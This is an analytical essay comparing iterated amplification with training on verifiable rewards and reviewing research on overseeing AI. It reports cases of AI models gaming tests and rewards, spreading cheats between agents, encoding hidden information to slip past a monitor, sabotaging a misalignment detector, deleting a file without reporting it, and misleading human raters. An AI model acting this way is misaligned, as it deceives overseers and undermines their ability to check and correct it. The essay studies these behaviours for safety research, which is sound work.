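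DeepSeek's proof grader is closer to amplification. DeepSeek trained it first on mathematicians' grades, then on labels made by combining many grader calls, which were more reliable than the verdict of a single call. The training used no answer key. Rubric rewards also divide the judging of an answer into smaller questions, but they usually don't divide those questions further. In training, decomposition has so far been more useful for building graders than for producing answers to imitate.

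### Why did companies turn to RLVR?

The computer scientist Wei Dai has asked what it implies that companies have relied mainly on RLVR. If a model trained on almost everything people have written could reason well enough, amplification should be able to raise its ability without limit, and companies would have less need for problems with known answers. Dai asked whether this impression is right and, if so, whether the weakness lies in language models, human reasoning or reasoning itself.

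The case for blaming the models is that their errors build up faster than extra copies can correct them, and Qwen3-Coder's results with three levels of helpers seem to fit this. One person who replied to Dai thought that models do have such a weakness but that developers can fix it. Another pointed out that people learn as they work and keep their intuitions about a problem, whereas a model's copies share only what they write down. But Ought's relay players lost the same understanding at every handover, so the loss isn't limited to models.

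If human reasoning is the weak point, better models won't be enough. Amplification approximates a huge imaginary team of people, and a model that learns to imitate that team can't solve a problem the team can't solve. Ought's experiments somewhat support this explanation, but they used few people and shallow splits. The hints that helped GPT-5.2 are slight evidence against it, because advice on how to split problems improved on the splits a strong model had chosen by itself.

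The third explanation applies to any reasoner. Thinking can only draw out what the evidence already collected implies. A large team of careful thinkers could not work out from first principles whether a new drug is safe, and a trial would often be cheaper than the thinking. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast, however good the reasoning.

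*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every problem a computer can solve has a recursive split, and that splitting can exponentially reduce the amount of text a model must keep in view. If each call can hold S symbols, the whole tree of calls can carry out a computation whose length grows exponentially with S, while an ordinary model would need to hold a text about as long as the computation. This does not contradict the argument about missing evidence, because the theorem covers only problems that already contain the information needed to solve them. It also guarantees only that a split exists, not that a model will find it.

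That argument is a poor explanation for mathematics, where companies first used RLVR. The statement of a problem and the rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid, so a grader adds reliability but no new evidence about the world. On this view, amplification in mathematics had all the necessary evidence but no reliable way to detect mistakes.

One reply questioned how different the two methods are. Much of RLVR consists of letting a model take a long time to solve a problem and then training it to get there faster, which is also the point of distillation. The comparison is fair if "faster" means in fewer attempts, since R1-Zero's individual answers became longer during training. An objection to this reply was that a model searching a huge space of ideas needs a sense of which ones are promising. Checkable problems in mathematics and code may teach that sense up to the level of human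 experts and somewhat further, but perhaps not indefinitely.

### A fourth explanation: cheap tasks came first

Companies may also have started with checkable tasks because they were the cheapest to train on. R1-Zero needed only a cheap training run and problems whose answers people had already written down. Amplification would have required experts to divide up problems, a model to imitate them, and many experiments to test whether the process stayed stable when repeated. A company could reasonably choose RLVR even if it thought amplification would work.

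This explains the timing better than the other three, because large gains were available for little money and nobody had to reach a limit of reasoning first. It explains what came next less well. When developers wanted rewards for work that no program can check, they mostly turned to rubrics and model judges rather than a full amplification loop. Those may again have been cheaper, but deeper decomposition may also not have worked well enough to be worth publishing.

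An experiment could separate these explanations without hard-to-judge tasks. Researchers could train one model with an amplification loop on mathematics problems with known answers, using the answers only to measure its progress. They would train a second model with RLVR on the same problems and with the same budget, including the cost of people's time. Repeating the experiment with stronger models, different ways of choosing the split, and questions that require real data would test each explanation.

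| Explanation | What the experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Language models reason too poorly | The loop keeps improving for more rounds with each new generation of models |
| Human reasoning is the limit | Stronger models don't help while people choose the splits, but do help when models choose them |
| Reasoning lacks evidence | The loop works in mathematics and stalls on empirical questions until the team can run experiments |
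| Checkable tasks were cheaper | The loop can match RLVR's gains but costs more |

The majority-vote training by He and colleagues, which ended in collapse, was a simple version of this loop without splitting up the problems. Adding a person or a model to do the splitting would show whether decomposition can prevent the collapse. If accuracy kept rising for many thousands of steps with the answers hidden, cost would become the most likely reason companies chose RLVR.

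## What do the gains say about amplification's competitiveness?

RLVR was the quickest way anyone found to improve models at mathematics and code, and amplification played no known part in the first gains. This doesn't show that amplification competed and lost, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two methods on the same tasks with the same budget. Christiano's claim about competitiveness was also not a prediction that companies would choose amplification for work a program can grade.

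### The claim and its conditions

In February 2017 Christiano argued that a method for making AI safe should also be competitive. Ideally, the safe system would be as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. The method shouldn't require extra engineering for each new field or much more data and computation, and it shouldn't restrict which techniques developers can use.

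His more exact standard was that the extra resources needed should shrink as a share of the total as systems become more powerful, and eventually approach zero. Suppose the extra amount is the square root of what a project would ordinarily need. A project that ordinarily needs 100 units would need 10 more, or 10 per cent, while one that needs 1,000,000 units would need 1,000 more, or 0.1 per cent. In the 2018 experiment, amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. If that ratio held in large training runs, amplification would miss the standard, because the extra share would never shrink.

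In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra says it is reasonable to expect that the finished system would cost no more to run than a conventional one, because it is also a trained model, only with weights produced by an unusual procedure. She leaves open whether anyone could afford to train it. RLVR has the advantage in training because a program can grade millions of attempts at almost no cost.

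Christiano said these aims might prove impossible to meet. In 2017 he put the odds that amplification could eventually train state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents safely at perhaps 50 per cent. He wanted competitiveness because he expected little restraint from developers. He thought a developer who was alone in using a safe but less efficient method would fall behind, and that by default the most efficient systems would come from whoever accepted the most risk. Regulation could change this, but the more efficiency developers had to give up for safety, the harder it would be to get agreement. He also expected research on amplification to stay scarce until someone stated the problem more clearly or gave a convincing demonstration. Companies' choice of RLVR is consistent with these expectations.

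In *Prize for probable problems*, a post inviting criticism of amplification, Christiano wrote that the long-term goal was to find, for each powerful AI technique, a safe counterpart that "works nearly as well". For the time being he was trying to match only two techniques: reinforcement learning in which a system learns directly from rewards for what it tries, and the AlphaZero approach, which also searches through predicted consequences. RLVR is of the first kind, so it is one of the ones amplification was meant to match.

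Training on checkable rewards is a less dangerous rival to amplification than the one Christiano worried about most. His 2018 essay *An unaligned benchmark* describes an AlphaZero-like system whose reward comes from people scoring sequences of actions and predicted observations. Such a system could earn high scores by controlling what its sensors show instead of improving the world. A sound answer key for mathematics leaves much less room for that sort of deception and costs far less than human scoring.

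Some critics doubted that amplification could ever be made to work as a whole. MIRI, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which complains that Christiano's answers to single objections tended to make other difficulties worse. Its author could see no "concrete setup" in which every part worked at once. Leaving several parts of a method unspecified makes it hard to refute, but also hard to test against competing methods.

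### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano came closer to forecasting the uneven progress of reasoning models in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first of its two parts, he describes a slow catastrophe that begins when machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". For example, trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob find out whether electing her would lead to the kind of society he wants, because the result comes too late and is too hard to judge.

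The first large gains of reasoning models were in mathematics and code, where a check takes seconds, as one would expect from this account. The imbalance remained in spring 2026, when Redwood Research estimated that agents could handle far longer software tasks if the results were easy to check than if they were hard to check.

Mathematics is nonetheless a poor example of what worried Christiano, which was that a measure can improve when the goal does not, as when a police force reduces the number of reported crimes without preventing any. Mathematicians want valid proofs, so a model that becomes very good at producing them has done no harm of this kind. The medical models that learned to satisfy written criteria with longer and less accurate answers are a much better example. Scores on real freelance projects, which people judge, rose steeply in about a year, and this also counts somewhat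 against the account.

The favoured tasks may differ from others in more than ease of measurement. Machine learning also does best with large collections of examples, and mathematics and code have those too. So the same pattern would appear if data mattered more than grading.

Others doubt that people would keep optimising a bad measure once they saw the results. The mathematician George Dantzig once had an early computer work out his ideal diet, which included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet called for 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for common sense. But Dantzig could see at once that the diets were wrong, and they had no effect unless he chose to follow them. A persuasive but mistaken medical answer has no such obvious flaw, and an AI agent may act on a bad plan before anyone reads it.

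In the comments under his post, Christiano said he was describing what would happen if people failed to align AI, and that he thought they would more likely succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, replied that a halfway failure would not last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI. Another commenter pointed out that this is most plausible when people can check the AI's proposed solutions, in which case supervising it would be fairly easy anyway.

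### Did amplification lose?

A company that had refused to use RLVR in early 2025 would have fallen well behind in mathematics and code, and it had no tested version of amplification to use instead. By Christiano's own standard, then, no competitive alternative was available when developers needed one. It would be too harsh to conclude that amplification lost to RLVR wherever answers are checkable, because nobody had compared the two. The 2018 experiment compared amplification with supervised learning on five small tasks and found that it did about as well. Nobody knows how a version built on a modern language model would compare with R1-Zero, though it would probably have cost more.

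Defenders can answer that amplification was never needed for tasks with checkable rewards. Christiano and colleagues divided tasks by where the training signal could come from and proposed amplification for tasks that had no other source. On this view, RLVR's success in mathematics is no more of a problem for amplification than AlphaGo Zero's success at Go.

This defence is weaker for whole models than for individual tasks, because developers train a single model on both mathematics and advice. Habits the model learns from checkable rewards may carry over to everything else it does. If outcome rewards make a model harder to oversee, using a safe method only for the remaining work won't prevent that. A developer who wanted amplification's safety would have to use it for mathematics too, where it has to compete with RLVR.

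Amplification now has a rival even on work where it had no strong one in 2018, because developers have found ways to reward such work with rubrics and model judges, even if these sometimes make answers worse. It is therefore harder to argue that amplification hasn't had the right test yet, on work without a strong rival. Eight years after the first paper, nobody has published a convincing demonstration on a task beyond human scale, which is also some evidence against amplification, even if cost explains part of the delay.

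The last, more generous reading is that RLVR is a version of the same loop, since it also trains a model to match a stronger system built around the model itself. If so, the loop has been a great success with only its grader changed.

The human grader was central to Christiano's proposal because he hoped the model would learn that person's judgement along with the skill. RLVR leaves the person out. A commenter on Cotra's summary made a related point, arguing that amplification itself is safe if each new model imitates the person and their helpers, but unsafe if the model tries to maximise a reward they give it. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to need the reward version. So the loop's basic structure is competitive, but its safety was always harder to establish.

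| Type of task | Main rival to amplification | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with known answers, code with tests | RLVR | Large gains from RLVR, no direct comparison |
| Proofs | Proof checkers and trained graders | Olympiad-level results, with some labels made by combining many grader calls |
| Work that experts can judge with time, such as medical advice and fiction | Rubrics and model judges | Better stories, but longer and less accurate medical answers in one test |
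| Work beyond any one person, such as a city's transit system | Waiting years for the outcome | No convincing test of amplification or of a quicker rival |

Amplification is clearly behind in the top row. The two methods could be compared in the third row, because experts could judge the results of both. Amplification was invented for the tasks in the bottom row, where it is hard to tell which method did better.

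### What outcome rewards may cost

That RLVR came first matters mainly if the two methods differ in safety, and Abram Demski argues in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) that they do. Ordinary language models learn mainly by imitating human text. He thinks this gives them the weak but valuable property of roughly doing what they seem to be doing. When an older model reasons step by step, the meaning of the words helps it reach the answer, at least in a loose sense.

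Training on outcomes removes the reason to expect this, because it rewards any pattern of text that leads to better answers. That could be sounder reasoning, but it could also be a phrase that happens to put the network into a useful state. In principle, a model could develop a private language. Demski quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that reinforcement learning is working properly when models "cease to speak English in their chain of thought". R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, which gave some early support to this worry.

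Demski is also concerned about goals. A model that imitates people picks up their informal understanding of a request, so it doesn't treat killing everyone as a cure for cancer. The harder a developer optimises for a stated reward, the more it matters that the reward is stated exactly right.

Some commenters disagreed. One expected any language a model invented for mathematics to remain intelligible, because a program still has to check the results. Another gave the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's attempted proof of the abc conjecture, which uses mathematical language of a sort but which few people can follow. Someone else thought that training with very rare rewards would be too slow to compete, so developers would have to keep giving frequent feedback, which leaves a model less freedom to develop dangerous plans. Demski answered that o1 was still a move in the wrong direction, away from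 imitating people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes AI forecasts, ranked four designs in the same discussion:

1. Models trained mostly on text, with a little human feedback, and connected to one another by hand-built procedures.
2. Models trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep the working honest.
3. The same, without those measures, so that the working drifts into a specialised jargon.
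4. Models that pass their thoughts along as numbers instead of text.

He expected each design on the list to be less safe and more capable than the one above it, and he expected companies to move down the list while telling themselves that all was well. The top design is the closest to amplification's team of helpers. If his ranking is right, the trade-off between safety and capability that amplification was meant to avoid remains. The ranking is a prediction, and he gave no measurements to support it.

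A broader case against reinforcement learning led to a disagreement on the forum LessWrong. The critic argued that training a chain of thought to solve harder problems encourages the model to hide information in it, plan ahead and exceed human ability in ways that are hard to anticipate. A defender of reasoning models replied that they are an improvement because they do more of their thinking in words that people can read, whereas an equally capable plain language model would have to do all of it inside the network.

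The critic and the defender held different things fixed. The defender conceded that adding reinforcement learning to a given language model increases the risk, and claimed only that, at a given level of ability, a weaker network with readable working is safer than a stronger one without it. Both can be true, but the defender's comparison matters more if companies would reach that level of ability anyway, and the critic's if they could still decide not to. The critic wanted them to decide against it, and thought society could enjoy the benefits of existing AI without pushing further.

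The most relevant comparison for amplification is with a model of similar ability that learned by imitating a team of a person and their helpers, but nobody has built one. Amplification trains the model on only the team's final answer, so the finished model may not produce any readable reasoning. People could inspect the team's questions and answers during training, but they might not be able to see how the finished model reaches its conclusions.

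### Approving steps instead of waiting for results

Cotra distinguishes broad reinforcement learning, in which people reward a system according to how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences, from narrow reinforcement learning, in which they reward each choice according to how reasonable it looks. She expected the narrow kind to be safer but less capable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) measured both effects at Google DeepMind in *MONA*.

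They were concerned with reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action looks harmless but makes a later cheat possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives an action credit for what follows. When choosing action i, the model learns to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces all the later terms with an overseer's opinion:

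rᵢ + aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the long run, made without seeing the results. The model can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.8, because the overseer checks only that each test is correct. The program then earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests, which lead to a total reward of 1.8, compared with 1.4 for thorough ones. Under MONA both kinds score 0.8, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial tests, even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick.

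Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did learn to write correct but very simple tests. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on good tests that it hadn't written. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the "right" decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A second model penalised any reference to nationality.

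The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalty by encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which the monitor did not detect. It described one Welsh teacher, whom the biased data labelled for acceptance, as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same income and expenses left "very little disposable income". The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about 70 per cent, which is roughly the best possible score without using nationality.

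The third test was a simple simulated grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box. The agent could score twice by using one box to block the camera, and it learned to do this when it was trained to plan far enough ahead. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to be trained to plan further ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a setting that avoided cheating.

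A variation on the loan experiment shows how easily the protection is lost. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, instead of asking for an opinion of the summary. The model soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected decisions again. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible, not on its outcome. This rules out some of the easiest ways of grading steps, including Math-Shepherd's method of continuing from a step to see how often the answer comes out right.

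Whether MONA's lower reward means worse performance depends on how good the original reward is. With a perfect reward, it does, as Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have struggled to teach it. In the test-writing experiment, the reward was flawed. Most of the points MONA lost there did not reflect better work, and the safer model was also better at the task. A safe method can therefore be competitive on real quality while scoring worse on the measure a company tracks.

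MONA would change little about the kind of training that produced R1-Zero. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as everything a model does before it receives a reward or a response from outside, so a chain of thought that ends in one graded answer is a single step. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step, so a model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or flatter the person who rates it. The method matters more for agents, which take many actions and can alter what people use to judge them.

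In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because the systems of the time were too weak and the stakes too low to justify its drawbacks. They recommended better monitoring instead, but warned against using ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model against its monitor, since the model may learn to hide the behaviour being monitored. That advice is nearly two years old, and agents now complete tasks that would take a skilled person days, so the case for accepting some of MONA's drawbacks is stronger.

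MONA limits a model to plans that the overseer can understand. Amplification could loosen that limit, because an overseer with capable helpers can understand more plans. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from a prediction market or a whole research team. But they caution that in the loan experiment, traders in a market might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so recommend the summary that the overseer didn't want.

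### The loop in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), amplification returns as a way to make AI more capable. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its research, and in March 2027 thousands of its AI systems working as researchers make two breakthroughs. One lets the model reason in numbers instead of text, which is the least safe of Kokotajlo's four designs. The other is a more efficient form of iterated distillation and amplification.

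In Kokotajlo and colleagues' version, the company gets better results from a model by letting it think longer, use tools, consult copies of itself and keep only the best answers, and then trains the next model to reach those results directly. They say that early forms of this had worked for years on mathematics and code because the answers could be checked. By 2027 in the story, models can judge "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for the loop to improve them at many tasks.

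In this loop, copies of the model do the thinking and the judging in place of a person, and the loop no longer relies on a human's choice of subquestions to pass on human values. In the story, this is dangerous. The new model, Agent-3, is honest only about things the training process can verify. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning problems but tells people what they want to hear on philosophical ones. The loop in the story is therefore highly competitive but lacks the safety that was Christiano's reason for proposing it.

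The writer Oscar Davies objects, in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, that Kokotajlo and colleagues give no evidence for the step from checkable to subjective tasks. They link to a 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues, whose experiment used five small algorithmic problems and left real-world tasks to future work. Davies calls success on wider tasks the crux of the forecast, and says that anyone who predicts it should explain how it will happen.

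When Davies posted the argument on LessWrong as *The AI 2027 report is not backed up by evidence*, a reader replied that he had misread the citation. The link supports an earlier sentence, not the claim about subjective tasks, and that sentence says only that self-improvement had seen "minor successes". Davies answered that the sentence is about self-improvement "for general intelligence", and that five algorithmic problems have nothing to do with that. Another reader said that a forecast is bound to be loose and that everyone could wait a year and see.

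Davies is right that the 2018 paper offers no support for the leap, and the reader is right that *AI 2027* didn't cite it as support. Neither point settles whether the leap will happen, which depends on whether models can judge open-ended work well enough to improve on what they already produce. By December 2026, three months before the date in the scenario, they could do this for some proofs and short stories. On Epoch AI's office tasks, they still preferred their own output to better work by people. A loop that relied on such a judge would train the next model to repeat the judge's mistakes.

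## What does this mean for overseeing open-ended work?

Checkable rewards don't solve the problem of overseeing open-ended work, and they make it more urgent. A developer can train a strong model on mathematics and code without anyone learning to judge a legal strategy or a research plan. People then use the model for those tasks too, because it is good enough to be worth consulting.

Under iterated amplification, the person who put together each answer would have had the latest copies of the model as helpers, so a round that improved the model would also have improved the team that defined a good answer. RLVR improves only the model, because the answer key doesn't change during training. The key also can't be used to judge answers to questions outside its subject.

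### Hard tasks without labels

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) prefers to describe oversight as supervising hard tasks, though people often describe it as supervising an agent smarter than themselves. The two problems are nearly equivalent, since hard tasks need a capable agent and people give capable agents hard tasks. He reduces each task to a yes-or-no question that has a true answer nobody can look up, such as whether a statement is true, whether one reply is better than another, or whether anyone came to harm during an agent's long series of actions.

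Companies can still pay people to answer most questions like these. Leike considers two ways to continue once people can't answer them. One is to have AI help with the judging, as in amplification, debate and model-written critiques. The other is to train a model on tasks that people can judge well and rely on it to generalise to the rest. A developer who trains a model on checkable tasks and then sells it as a general assistant relies heavily on the second approach.

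Progress in oversight is hard to measure without known correct answers. Researchers can run a program to see whether it works, or pay a better expert to check an ordinary rater's verdict. But they can't wait to see the outcome when a bad one means someone gets hurt, and eventually there is no better expert to pay. Leike therefore suggests planting a flaw in an answer and checking whether a judge notices that it got worse. Researchers don't need to know how good the original was, because the flawed version is almost certainly worse. They can also train a model to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. However, planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes models make by themselves.

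### Alignment research as the hard case

The hard task that matters most to Leike is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He hopes to build a system slightly better than people at this research, align it well enough to trust its results, and use those results to align its successors. But researchers often disagree about what good alignment research is, and they have few correct answers to train such a system on. His plan depends on the claim that "evaluation is easier than generation", which he thinks holds particularly well for alignment research.

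Convincing mistakes are unusually harmful in AI safety research. If a model wrongly concludes that a training method is safe, a company may use that method on a more capable system, which then does the next round of safety research. Models have already overstated their results in Epoch AI's research tests.

A model could also do such research badly on purpose. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic study in which a model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being detected. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, only partly corrected the problem. The model then behaved well in conversation but not in programming, so its conversation was a poor guide to whether it could be trusted with other work.

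### Cheating where there is a check

Tasks with automatic checks need oversight too. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 per cent, and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

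The wide range is encouraging because it suggests that cheating depends on how a company trains its models and doesn't simply rise with ability. But even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, an agent given a million tasks would cheat on 8,000 of them, and somebody would have to find those cases.

Forbidden shortcuts are difficult to find. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, five leading models all took them in security tests run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that had not prompted any model to cheat. When testers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. The institute used another model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its counts as lower bounds because that monitor may have missed some cases.

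*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. It builds a detectable way of cheating into each task, so that a program can record whether the agent used it. This usefully measures how willing a model is to cheat, but it can't detect cheats that nobody planted. It also doesn't extend easily to a research plan, where the most likely way to cheat is to sound more certain than the evidence allows.

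### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, which creates a further problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, built on six frontier models, had to solve programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade the only way to pass it. An agent could still behave well by submitting correct code or reporting the fault.

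In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Agents also cheated without an example to copy. When lone agents were told in one sentence that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

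Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. That cheat was nearly always labelled as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

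Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often gave its acceptance as their reason. The cheat may also show them how to pass a test that every honest program fails, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Correcting the labels would remove the permission, but agents could still copy the method unless the code was hidden.

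The effect was strongest within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39 against 32 per cent). In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. None of these agents learned permanently from what they saw, because Vaid did no training. Training the next model on a team's accepted work could make the habit last.

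Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which model copies more may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often models start cheating in ordinary use.

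### Training on approval

Models can exploit the weaknesses of human raters, even when there is no faulty test to exploit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models that are now very old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged each model's output on 250 questions, from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

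| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 18.3 points higher after training |

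Approval rose in every case while correctness barely changed. In the first row, where each question had two possible answers, people ended up doing worse than random guessing. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people thought of even when it was wrong.

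Wen and colleagues trained the programming model to pass two simple tests rather than to win human approval, because they had found that people checked programs with about two simple tests each. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), so a simple automatic check can miss the same faults as a person in a hurry. An appendix reports a smaller effect when training rewarded true correctness, so the flawed reward probably caused much of the harm, but perhaps not all of it.

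Looking inside the models did not help either. A detector that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did no better than chance on these models, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

A research group would spend far longer than three minutes checking an important result, but these rates give a sense of what more persuasive mistakes could do to research. Suppose a model submits 100 findings, of which 80 are sound, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of the sound ones. If they also accept 41 per cent of the unsound ones, about 10 per cent of accepted findings are wrong. If they accept 65 per cent of the unsound ones, about 15 per cent are wrong. For a project that relies on five accepted findings, the chance that all five are sound then falls from 58 to 44 per cent. Reviewers would also be accepting more of the model's work, which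 could easily look like progress.

### Critics and legible answers

The simplest way to help a judge is to have a model point out flaws. A judge may need an hour to find a bug but only a minute to check one that somebody has pointed out. Leike describes OpenAI experiments in which researchers trained a critic model to find bugs that people had inserted into a model's code. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. He estimates that the improvement was equivalent to using about 30 times as much pretraining compute, though the researchers tested the critic on the same kind of inserted bugs it had trained on.

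The more important test was whether the critic helped people judge if programs were correct without running them. Leike calls the result "a resounding maybe". People were more accurate on average with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. A stronger critic might do better, but it would still help only if the judge could tell a real flaw from an invented one, which is much easier in a program than in a plan for a research field.

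OpenAI also tried training models to write answers that are easier to check. Using school mathematics problems, it trained three models: an honest prover to write correct solutions that convince a small verifier, a sneaky prover to write wrong solutions that convince it, and the verifier to tell the two apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged more accurately and took less time. When OpenAI instead trained the honest prover only to be correct, people's accuracy fell.

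That second result matters for RLVR because the reward was accurate and the work still became harder for people to judge. But the models trained to be legible solved far fewer problems than they might have. Leike thought the mistake was using the same text for the model's working and its explanation. He suggested letting a model reason freely first and then write a clear solution, though his team had not tried this. Reasoning models already separate the two, so researchers could use them to test his suggestion. But the procedure needs problems with known answers to decide which prover is honest, so any gain in legibility would have to carry over from those problems to open-ended work.

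### Debate

In a debate between two AI systems, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the dispute. Debate is closely related to amplification, but the debaters choose which part of the question to examine, and nobody has to work through the whole tree of subquestions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debaters could read the story. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. With weaker models as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Persuasive skill that misleads a judge when one model argues alone may therefore help the judge when an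 equally skilled opponent can reply.

But these judges lacked information, not ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. It also beat having the weaker judge model answer the question itself when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on the other tasks. Open-ended research is usually more like those other tasks, because everyone may have read the same papers and still be unable to tell which plan will work.

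A dishonest debater can also win with an argument too large to check. Suppose it supports a false claim with 100 steps, one of which is wrong but can't feasibly be found. The honest opponent can recognise that the conclusion is false but cannot identify the wrong step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem with two models. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then challenges one probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

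The estimator doesn't have to find the mistake. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion even though no single step looks bad.

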